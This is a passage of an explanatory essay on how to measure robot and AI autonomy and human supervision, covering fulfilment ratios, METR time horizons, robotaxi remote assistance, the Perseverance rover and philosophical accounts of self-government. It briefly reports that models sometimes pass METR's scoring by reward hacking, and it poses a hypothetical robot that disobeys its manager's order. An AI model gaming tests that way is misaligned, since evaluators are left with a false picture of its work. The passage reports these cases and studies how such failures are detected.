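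All three settings differ between these two sets, so comparing the sets does not show how much each setting contributes. Goodrich and colleagues therefore also tried other combinations, and found that fulfilment rose with the time allowed and depended on both the discount factor and the reliability of the robot's movements. Each policy was optimal for the rewards it was given, so a robot can act optimally under its designer's scoring and still never finish the job without help.

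### Which starting states should count

The definition covers every possible starting state, including hopeless ones. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a ground robot dropped from an aeroplane. They therefore define a second success potential that includes only trajectories from specified initial states, but the fulfilment ratio uses the unrestricted one.

After leaving out the aeroplane, we still have to decide how much each remaining state should count. Suppose a concourse can be in any of 100 arrangements when cleaning begins. Robot C copes with 90 of them and fails in the other ten, which involve problems such as scaffolding and burst pipes and together occur on one night in a thousand. Robot D copes with 99 and fails in only one, but that one occurs every Friday, when market stalls are left up.

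| | Share of arrangements in which it succeeds | Share of nights on which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot C | 90% | 99.9% |
| Robot D | 99% | About 86% |

Counting arrangements makes robot D look nearly independent, although somebody has to come in for it every week. The manager would want robot C.

The definition can accommodate this, because Goodrich and colleagues leave open how to measure the size of a set and mention probability as one option. Their grid-world demonstration in effect uses probability, since likely trajectories turned up more often than unlikely ones in its 50 runs. All the runs began in the same corner, so they did not test other starting states. A robot that goes astray on 10% of its moves could, with enough bad luck, wander for all 60 steps and miss the goal. The full set of possible trajectories therefore includes failures even when a sample of 50 does not. Success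 in 50 of 50 runs is a reasonable estimate of the probability of success, but it overstates the share of possible trajectories that reach the goal.

A drawback of weighting by probability is that fulfilment then depends on the robot's setting, and changes if the market moves to Tuesdays and Fridays. Rare disasters also have almost no effect on the score. A van that leaves the road on one trip in 100,000 would score 0.99999, the same as if it merely arrived late on that trip. When they discuss teams, Goodrich and colleagues suggest weighting trajectories by their usefulness as well as their probability. Fulfilment would need something similar, with a heavy weight on crashes.

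Fulfilment alone also favours robots that attempt little, so Goodrich and colleagues do not use it to rank them. They place one robot at a higher level of autonomy than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. In another experiment, they ran three policies through the same 50 trials. The weakest reached the goal only twice, but in one of those trials the other two failed. The strongest therefore did not rank above the weakest, despite succeeding far more often. Goodrich and colleagues accept that this may seem counter-intuitive and point out that a team could exploit the difference. But one lucky run is a poor reason for an owner choosing a single robot to treat the two as incomparable.

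This ranking also departs from the supervision criterion. When a person helps a robot to steer or to recognise objects, the robot will succeed in more cases, and Goodrich and colleagues say that its level of autonomy has risen. They do take into account that the person has less attention left for other work. But if a robot reaches twice as many goals because someone keeps helping it, the team has become more capable, while the robot can do no more on its own than before.

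### The washing machine and the ant

The ALFUS framework scores mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence on three separate axes. Huang and colleagues separate them because the conventional notion of autonomy, which concerns only human interaction, would rate a washing machine as highly autonomous even though its work is undemanding.

Mission complexity depends on factors such as the number of subtasks, the precision required, and how much the machine has to coordinate with others and replan during the job. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how fast these change.

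For the environment, the group also considered a more general measure, the ratio of the number of choices open to a robot to the number that would work. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. Where no choice would work, it is infinite. The group proposed adding a measure of how hard each solution is to carry out, because the ratio alone does not capture this. On a bridge, all of a robot's choices may be correct, but it matters a great deal whether the bridge is twice as wide as the robot or only 5% wider.

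People often asked the group whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle when both are fully autonomous. On a single scale for everything, both might get the top score for independence and differ only in the complexity of their tasks and surroundings. If the scale is relative to a context, equal scores may mean quite different things. Huang and colleagues lean towards the relative view, because the same surroundings can be hard for one machine and easy for another. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, and a small one may do the opposite.

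It would be convenient to combine the three scores into one. The group's general consensus was that a single number would be over-simplified, and some of its own examples show why. Here are three machines whose scores all add up to 15:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |

The machine that scores 8 for independence does a simple job with little help. The machine that scores 7 for its mission does a much harder job in easy surroundings, with somewhat more help. An owner who needed a complicated job done would choose the second machine, and one who had no staff to spare would choose the first. Both machines total 15, so the total would not help either owner decide.

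Averages can also hide a weakness that undermines a system's other abilities. A vehicle that is good at tactical manoeuvres but perceives its surroundings poorly probably cannot carry out those manoeuvres alone. In such a case, Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score instead of the average. The choice of weights is another difficulty. In an illustration of a scoring tool, they multiply scores of 6 and 8 by weights of 1 and 1.2 and divide the sum by two, which gives 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in an ordinary weighted average, gives about 7.1. The group had not decided whether weights should always add up to a fixed total.

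None of the three axes measures how well the machine does the work. Huang and colleagues put tolerances, repeatability and safety margins into the mission goals, and considered moving some of a machine's own performance into a "hidden" fourth axis. Leaving them in the goals works as long as everyone reads the goals, because two floor scrubbers could score the same on all three axes when one has to leave the floor fit for an operating theatre and the other for a car park.

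### Difficulty in human working time

Evaluators measure the difficulty of software tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes to complete them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses this scale in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model would be expected to succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

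To calculate these figures, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which METR set out in an analysis of March 2026. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is:

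probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, METR's curve put the horizon at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate but only a little over one hour for 80%. An owner who could accept failure half the time might give it a day and a half's work, while one who could accept failure only a fifth of the time would have to limit it to tasks of about an hour. Neither figure is more correct, since they describe the same model under different standards.

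Horizons have since grown, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure those above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for November 2026 and describes the models' capabilities as also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

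Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours are the time a person would take to do the tasks. METR explicitly rejects reading them as the time the model can work by itself, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A long running time does not produce a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, the concourse robot's month of unattended cleaning was a three-hour job done about thirty times, and it does not show whether the robot could handle a job that takes a person ninety hours. Time horizon and neglect time can thus differ greatly. The thermostat can run for years on a task that would take a person seconds, while a coding agent may finish a person's day of work in a few hours.

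METR (2026) also notes that a horizon of 12 hours does not mean a system can be left unsupervised on every shorter task. It adds that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. If a manager hands over ten tasks that are right at the horizon, about five will come back wrong, and someone will have to check the work to find out which.

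A model's failures are predictable to some extent. METR found that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the reliable third beforehand could leave the model alone with those tasks, whatever its overall average, but the horizon does not help identify them.

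For work that nobody will check, the high-reliability end of the curve matters most, but researchers know least about it. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Extending the March curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to that level would give a horizon well under a minute, but the curve is least trustworthy there. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated the figures as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. A sound measurement at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

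The scale is also approximate. METR (2026) reported that only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

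Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always increase its difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

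Models with longer horizons should need less supervision, but not proportionally less. METR notes that a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and that each failure will take a person longer to fix. If ten interventions of three minutes become five of eight minutes, the person's work rises from 30 minutes to 40.

### The standard behind a passing score

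METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, but other people may apply a higher standard to the same work. The blog emptysqua.re describes a METR follow-up on AI-written changes to software projects that had all passed the automatic tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes for breaking unrelated code, ignoring the project's conventions or not really fixing the bug. The models therefore needed no help with any of the changes if the tests are the standard, but needed it with about half of them if the maintainers' judgement is.

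The gap has not closed with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. METR's November results were similar. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

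These results concern work whose quality a program cannot easily check, so they do not contradict METR's long time horizons. Such work is difficult to delegate because models are worse at it and because a person has to read the result to find out whether the model did it badly.

### Failures that nobody reports

How much supervision a machine needs depends on how often it fails and whether it signals its failures. Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot can sense when a tree has stopped it, so it could at least call for help. But a robot driving into a dead end still appears effective, because it is getting closer to its target. The robot detects no problem, so only a person who can see the map will step in.

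The concourse robot, which jammed on ten nights out of 360, shows how much checking a robot needs if it doesn't report its failures. If it sends a message whenever it jams, the station needs someone on call who will come in ten times. If it sends nothing, somebody has to check it every night, which at ten minutes a night takes 60 hours a year to discover ten jams. The failure rate is the same in both cases, and so is fulfilment, which measures whether a trajectory succeeds, not whether anyone is told when it fails.

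Real alarms fall between these extremes. Suppose the robot reports eight of its ten jams a year and also sends 30 false alarms. Someone comes in 38 times a year, and two jams go unnoticed until morning. The manager can cancel the nightly check only if she can tolerate two dirty mornings a year. Otherwise she has to keep it, and the eight correct messages save her very little.

Some failures are also much harder for a machine to detect than others. A cheap sensor can detect a jammed wheel because the wheel draws more current. But if the robot's map omits the strip of floor behind the luggage trolleys, the robot will finish its route, record a complete clean and return to its dock. It would need better knowledge of the concourse to notice that it had missed the strip, and with that knowledge it probably would not have missed it.

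Strictly, someone who checks the floor after the robot has docked is inspecting the result, not supervising the robot, because supervision means monitoring a machine at work. The distinction is useful when there is time to fix mistakes afterwards. For example, a programmer can read an agent's code the next day and throw it away. But if the floor has to be dry for the first passengers, a check at four in the morning is too late, so the person has to look while the robot can still go back. For a van on a public road, only a check made during the drive can prevent a crash.

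METR has the same problem in its own tests. A model sometimes passes the automatic scoring by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR therefore uses keyword searches and other AI models to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it publishes a time horizon.

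## Does remote, earlier or hidden human help count as supervision?

People can help a robot without being near it. Suppose the station's cleaning robot sends a picture to a call centre whenever a suitcase blocks its way. Or suppose a technician spends each afternoon drawing the exact route the robot will follow that night, or a porter clears the benches and trolleys off the concourse before it leaves its dock. In each case the concourse is empty at two in the morning, but people still do some of the work, whether from another place, at an earlier time, or by changing the surroundings.

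Distance alone does not affect whether someone is supervising a robot. A call-centre worker who watches the robot through its camera, ready to correct it, supervises it just as a guard on the concourse would. If she does other work until the robot calls, she is not supervising it, but she intervenes if her answer changes what it does. If the robot cannot finish the floor without her answer, it has not worked independently that night. The technician and the porter are harder to classify, because both have gone home by the time the robot starts.

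Three things determine how much a machine depends on remote help: who starts the contact, whether the machine can wait safely for an answer, and whether the person advises it or drives it. If a person has to notice the problem, someone must watch all the time. If the machine cannot wait safely, someone must always be free to answer. While a person is driving, the machine is not doing that part of the job.

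### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies employ people, unseen by passengers, who send advice or commands to the cars from elsewhere. This is called remote assistance. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff give only information or advice and cannot drive the lorries. The other companies described mostly similar limits.

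| Company | Usual remote help | Most direct control allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggesting driving choices, or approving those the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approving the vehicle's plan or suggesting another path | None |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | None |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path, short nudges forwards or backwards | Driving at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
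| Waymo | Answering questions, suggesting paths | Moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | Assessing the scene, suggesting a path | None |

In most of these schemes, the vehicle starts the contact. Waymo said in its reply that its agents do not watch particular cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a general pool. Tesla's staff also work from a queue of requests. Zoox says that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle asks. They may therefore be supervising cars that never ask for help, depending on how closely they watch.

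The vehicles can also usually wait for help. An Aurora lorry is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers its request. A Waymo car that loses its connection can drive on until it finds a place to stop. The companies conclude that their vehicles are safe without remote staff. But a car that can avoid a crash without help may still need help to finish the trip. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds that the companies' argument assumes that a vehicle in difficulty can always reach a safe place without advice.

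Waiting can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The cars eventually completed their trips. A company with enough staff for an ordinary night can have too few when one event makes hundreds of cars need attention at once.

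### How much help the taxis get

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles are parked at any moment and no agent has a fixed set of vehicles.

Waymo's weekly totals give a better idea of how much help each trip receives. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the agents were always busy, each trip would get less than two minutes of an agent's time on average. The true figure must be lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting.

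The staffing ratio may have changed since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November. Waymo recalled all of them because its taxis had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that does not detect a closed lane will not send a request about it, so agents who wait for requests cannot prevent that kind of mistake.

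All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, and several called the figure confidential. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much help the cars need. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by early 2026. That suggests its cars have got better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

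### Advice that decides what the car does

Every company says that its vehicles can refuse unsafe advice. Waymo's agents, for example, can propose a path, and the car can delay taking it if a cyclist is coming. A remote driver, by contrast, needs an up-to-date picture of the road, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Such delays matter less for advice if the car keeps checking the road itself.

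However, the check does not always work. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. By the definition used here, the worker's answer was an intervention because it led the car to pass the bus, even though the worker did not steer. Advice that only confirms what a car was already about to do is not an intervention, although it takes up just as much of the worker's time.

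### What California's reports counted

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or safety requires it, most often when a test driver takes over. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than nine million miles of testing (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026).

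The reports omit commercial service under a deployment permit, driving on private roads or in other states, and simulation. They therefore leave out most of what Waymo, the largest operator, does. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Waymo reported 3,346,708 test miles in California for 2025. In February 2026, its whole fleet was driving more than that every week.

Disengagement counts also omit remote advice, because a car that takes advice normally stays in autonomous mode. In its letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised a discrepancy that it found unexplained. A former remote operator for Waymo reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the system and step in about 30 times a day, yet Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. He may have been counting remote help that the state's definition excluded.

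Even the disengagements that companies did report are hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog points out that Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treats the drop as a sign of worse performance. It might be, but the figure can also fall because a company moves its tests to harder streets or tells its drivers to take over sooner. The state warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

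California dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV accepts the argument that the old reports could hide important failures among routine deactivations. Companies must now report certain system failures and, for driverless cars, immobilisations. A car is immobilised when it stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to wait for someone to retrieve it or to drive it, in person or remotely.

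The new reports give a better picture of serious failures, but they still leave out remote advice that works, as it presumably does most of the time. A car that stops, requests help and then drives on has not been immobilised under this definition, so the public will not know that anyone helped. Failed advice may appear in the reports, because companies must describe what they tried before someone moved an immobilised car.

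### The Mars rover

Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone on Earth to drive a rover there the way Tesla's staff can drive a taxi remotely. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the delay as about twenty minutes each way, though at the average distance of 225 million kilometres it would be about twelve and a half. On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, with a twenty-minute delay each way, it would have travelled about 65 metres between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving a reply.

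People therefore do most of their work between drives. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes how planners for the older Curiosity rover examine the latest images and the rover's condition, then write and transmit the next sequence of instructions. Each cycle usually lasts a day, or a few days at most, while other teams plan further ahead. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) reports that experts also draft Perseverance's long routes from orbital images and assess the ground near the rover.

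Perseverance's planners normally choose waypoints no more than 100 metres apart for each drive, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover then has to reach them safely, and its onboard navigation can steer around obstacles. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) estimates that Perseverance has driven about 90% of its distance autonomously. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover had driven more than 45 kilometres in total by October 2026.

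The 90% is a share of the distance driven, not of the work. The longest stretch Perseverance has driven without human involvement is only hundreds of metres. Before the rover's arm moves, people on Earth also check that it will not hit anything. The rover is therefore independent for a single drive, but not for a journey of several kilometres.

The planners initiate contact on a regular schedule and send commands in advance instead of steering the rover. The rover can usually wait, because a parked vehicle on Mars is in little danger overnight. When the earlier rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, people on Earth took 39 Martian days to analyse the problem and free it. Such slow help was enough because the rover was in no immediate danger.

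### When another machine does the planning

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models planned the Perseverance rover's routes in place of the human planners. They analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and generated a path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The two drives covered 210 and 246 metres.

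These drives needed less human planning, but the rover itself was no more capable than before. It still received waypoints from Earth, although software now generated them instead of human planners. We can say that autonomy increased only if we treat the rover and the planning software as one system. Even that system was not independent of people, because engineers checked the plan before sending it.

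A different piece of software did move decisions to Mars. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe an onboard planner that reschedules the rover's activities on the spot to waste less time and energy. The rover previously could not do this without instructions from Earth. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software, delivered in late 2023, has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%.

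### A humanoid in the home

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. At the launch, 1X said the robot would do some chores by itself. The owner could book a session with a company employee for a chore it did not know, and the employee would see through the robot's cameras and could control it with a virtual-reality headset.

In these sessions, the owner starts the contact by making a booking. The robot can usually wait until an operator is free, because laundry will stay in the basket, but a robot that gets stuck holding a hot pan cannot wait long. If folding the laundry takes half an hour, an operator who controls the robot's movements works for the whole half-hour, so the owner saves effort only by passing the work to someone else.

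A visitor may not be able to tell that an operator is controlling a robot. Kim and colleagues cite a six-week field study in which people's judgements about whether a robot was acting alone or under remote control depended on what they believed autonomous robots could do. To know how independent NEO was when it folded a shirt, the visitor would have to ask who was controlling it.

The operator's work can also help after the session ends. 1X presented these sessions as a way for the robot to learn new chores. Motional says that routes its remote staff have reviewed can become training data for its cars. A car that later passes a similar obstacle without remote help does so partly because someone helped another car months earlier.

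### Work done before the robot starts

Kim and colleagues classify what people do in advance as human involvement before runtime, the period when the robot is operating. Only people can act before runtime, so the category contains just one form of autonomy, non-deterministic autonomy, which depends on how much of the robot's behaviour people leave open. A robot that is given only a destination and has to find its own way has more of this autonomy than one instructed to go "forward 1m, turn left, forward 1m".

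They admit that they do not know how to measure this. One could count the "if" statements in the robot's program, or assess the variety of surroundings the robot might meet or the sophistication of the part that selects its actions. But in each case, they note, the program would still determine what the robot does in a given context. Counting "if" statements could also mislead, because a program with a thousand of them may just be a list of scripted responses, while a trained neural network may contain hardly any and cope with far more situations.

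How much of a robot's behaviour people specify is also different from how much work they put into it. A technician can script a route across the concourse in ten minutes, while writing software that finds its own route across any concourse might take a team several years. The second robot's behaviour is less specified because people did far more work before runtime. Counting hours of preparation against a robot's autonomy would therefore rank the scripted robot as more autonomous.

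Olsen and Goodrich nevertheless warn against ignoring the hours people spend developing a robot. A robot may run for a long time without attention, they write, but to improve it the designer has to re-engineer and reprogram it, and this "is a form of interaction". The robot's working time can be only a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

Suppose engineers work on a laboratory robot for 200 hours to get 50 hours of unattended running. If their work counts as interaction, the robot's attention demand is 200/250, or 80%. If the same software then runs on 1,000 robots for 50 hours each, each robot's share of the engineering is 12 minutes, and attention demand falls to about 0.4%. Olsen and Goodrich's warning therefore matters most for prototypes, which people adjust after almost every trial, and much less for a finished product that many people use for years.

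### Surroundings arranged for the robot

People can also reduce a robot's need for help by giving it an easier place to work. The welding robot's orderly factory is an extreme case. Robotaxi companies do this to a lesser degree when they choose which streets to serve.

People can choose where a rover drives on Mars, even though they can't move the rocks in its way. Early in Perseverance's mission, its planners rejected a kilometre-long drive through a rugged area called Séítah and chose a longer route around it, which they expected the rover's navigation software to cover faster. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making* attributes their confidence mainly to earlier drives that had gone well on similar ground. How far Perseverance has driven autonomously therefore depends partly on people's skill in choosing terrain that suits it.

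None of this is supervision, since nobody is watching the machine while it works. But a month of unattended cleaning is weaker evidence of the robot's ability if a porter clears the concourse every evening. Waymo's cars similarly depended on traffic lights that San Francisco had not installed for robots, and they worked much less well when the power cut turned the lights off.

Preparing the surroundings may also require repeated work. If the station buys benches that fold against the wall, it pays for them once. But a porter who spends 15 minutes moving benches every night does as much work for the robot as one who spends 15 minutes rescuing it, and the only advantage is that he can do it before he goes home.

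### Which earlier work should count

Someone might object that there is no sensible place to stop counting human help. If the technician's afternoon counts against the robot's autonomy, then so should the years of work by its programmers, the people who labelled its training images and the engineers who designed its motors. No machine would then be autonomous, because every machine depends on a vast amount of human work. Kim and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that robots can never act on goals of their own because people create them and supply their inputs.

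The argument would also rule out autonomy in people. Kim and colleagues mention Nietzsche's view that only a self-caused being could be autonomous, which arguably leaves nobody autonomous, since every event has earlier causes. In reply, they compare robots to a grounded child, who can still make decisions and pursue goals within the limits her parents place on her independence. The comparison shows that an agent can be autonomous despite human influence, but not how much preparation by humans would rule autonomy out.

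A better reply distinguishes help with a particular job from the work of making something able to do jobs of that kind. A surgeon's teachers are not supervising today's operation just because they trained her. But if she has to phone one of them halfway through to ask where to cut, she has not done it independently. Much the same is true if the teacher studied the patient's scans that morning and wrote out every cut for her, because that is also help with this particular operation.

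One way to apply the distinction is to ask how much human work one more job of the same kind would take. The concourse robot with a general navigation system needs none for another night. The technician who draws a new route every afternoon has to draw another, and the porter who moves the benches has to move them again. People have to plan Perseverance's next drive, and NEO's operator has to fold the next basket of laundry unless the robot has learned how. The programmers' years of work do not count, because nobody has to repeat them for the next job.

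The test avoids the absurd conclusion that no machine is autonomous, but it depends on what counts as a job of the same kind. A taxi company may have to prepare for months before it enters a new city. That preparation adds a great deal of human work to the first trip there but none to the next trip in a city the company already serves. A factory robot that repeats one scripted movement also does well on the test, since the next weld takes no new human work. It would do badly if every car body were different and an engineer had to write a new script for each.

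Some machines also do a job only once. If engineers spend three years scripting every movement of a probe for a single landing, building the probe and helping it land are largely the same work. Nobody may be able to correct the probe as it lands, so it is unsupervised by the narrow definition. But if a different landing site would require a new script, the engineers have done in advance much of what a more independent probe would do for itself.

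## Can a robot be autonomous if people set its tasks?

Suppose the station's cleaning robot needs no help at all. Nobody watches it, answers its calls, draws its routes or moves benches out of its way. People have still contributed one thing, because the manager decided that the floor should be clean. Many philosophers think that this alone stops the robot from being autonomous. Their argument goes like this:

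1. To be autonomous is to govern oneself.
2. Governing oneself includes choosing one's own ends, as well as the means to them.
3. People chose the concourse robot's ends.
4. The concourse robot is therefore not autonomous, however long it works alone.

The conclusion follows from premises that don't involve time, so even if the robot cleaned unattended for a century, the purpose of the work would still be the manager's.

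The argument has to be about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. The robot does choose subgoals, such as getting round a suitcase, but only as a means to cleaning the floor. If choosing subgoals were enough for self-government, almost any machine that plans a route would qualify.

### One word with two meanings

The philosopher Pim Haselager argued in 2005 that "autonomy" in robotics came to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. An engineer who calls the concourse robot autonomous and a philosopher who denies it may therefore both be right. Haselager thought this difference ruled out a straightforward debate about whether a robot is autonomous, and he looked for an account of goals, based on the body, that might bring the two sides together.

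A machine can work without human intervention and still have no say in its goals, so treating these two meanings of autonomy as one can lead to bad inferences. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes such an inference. It starts from autonomy as self-government and the ability to decide one's goals, then says that "hence" autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention.

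However, the two meanings don't correspond neatly to robotics and philosophy. Some computer scientists have required autonomous agents to generate their own goals since at least the 1990s, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still defines a self-directed AI system partly by whether it generates its own goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls choosing the means to external goals "weak" autonomy and setting one's own goals and values "strong" autonomy, and places both on a continuum.

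If autonomy is a spectrum, a robot might become more autonomous when people leave more of the decisions to it, but running for longer does not make it more autonomous.

### What three orders leave to the robot

Many engineers would deny that a self-governing machine has to choose its ends. On their view, discretion over the means is enough. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, analyse how much discretion one agent gives another. In "closed" delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In "open" delegation, the client asks for a result, or for something abstract, and leaves the other agent to work out how to achieve it. The station manager could give her robot any of these three orders:

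| Order | What the manager decides | What she leaves to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow this route" | The path | Keeping to the path |
| "Clean the hall by six" | The result and the deadline | When to start, where to go first, how to get round obstacles |
| "Keep the station presentable" | A general aim | What counts as presentable, which jobs that requires, when to do them and when to do nothing |

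Even an instruction to follow a set route leaves some decisions to the robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that an autonomous agent must at least monitor and adapt its actions while it carries them out. If a wheel slips on a wet tile, the robot has to correct its course.

A robot told to "clean the hall by six" can clean a hall with six bays in 720 different orders. But the number of options is a poor guide to how much autonomy they allow. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, recalls the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. He makes choices all day but lacks autonomy because none of his options is adequate. Likewise, being able to choose among 720 equally good orders adds little to a robot's autonomy.

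The instruction "Keep the station presentable" leaves a floor-scrubbing robot with more important decisions. Suppose a passenger drops a milkshake by the ticket gates at half past five. If the robot cleans it up immediately, it blocks the gates during rush hour, but if it waits, someone may slip. The robot has to judge which is worse. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the "activation problem" because an agent has to decide whether to act, when, and how, including whether to ask someone or deliberately hold back. Now suppose a man is asleep on a bench. Whether he makes the station less presentable depends on whom the station is for, and the manager may not realise that she has left the robot to decide this.

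Whether something is an end or a means also depends on the order. If the order is "clean the hall by six", the clean hall is the end. If it is "keep the station presentable", the clean hall is one means among several, and the robot might leave the hall for an hour to collect litter from the platforms. A vague order can therefore make a robot choose goals that a precise order would have specified. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a similar progression for AI agents in supply chains. People own the goals at every level, but as autonomy increases, the agents take over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting goals.

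A philosopher can reply that interpreting another person's end is different from having one's own. Suppose the robot decides that a presentable station needs tidy flower beds, and the manager says that she never meant the flowers. If the robot simply corrects its interpretation, it was pursuing her end rather than its own.

Even disobeying the order would not show that the robot had a goal of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe "hyper-critical help", in which an agent abandons the task to serve interests that the client overlooked. If the robot learns that a special train will arrive at ten to six and leaves the floor dirty so that it will be dry for the passengers, it disobeys the manager to serve her interests.

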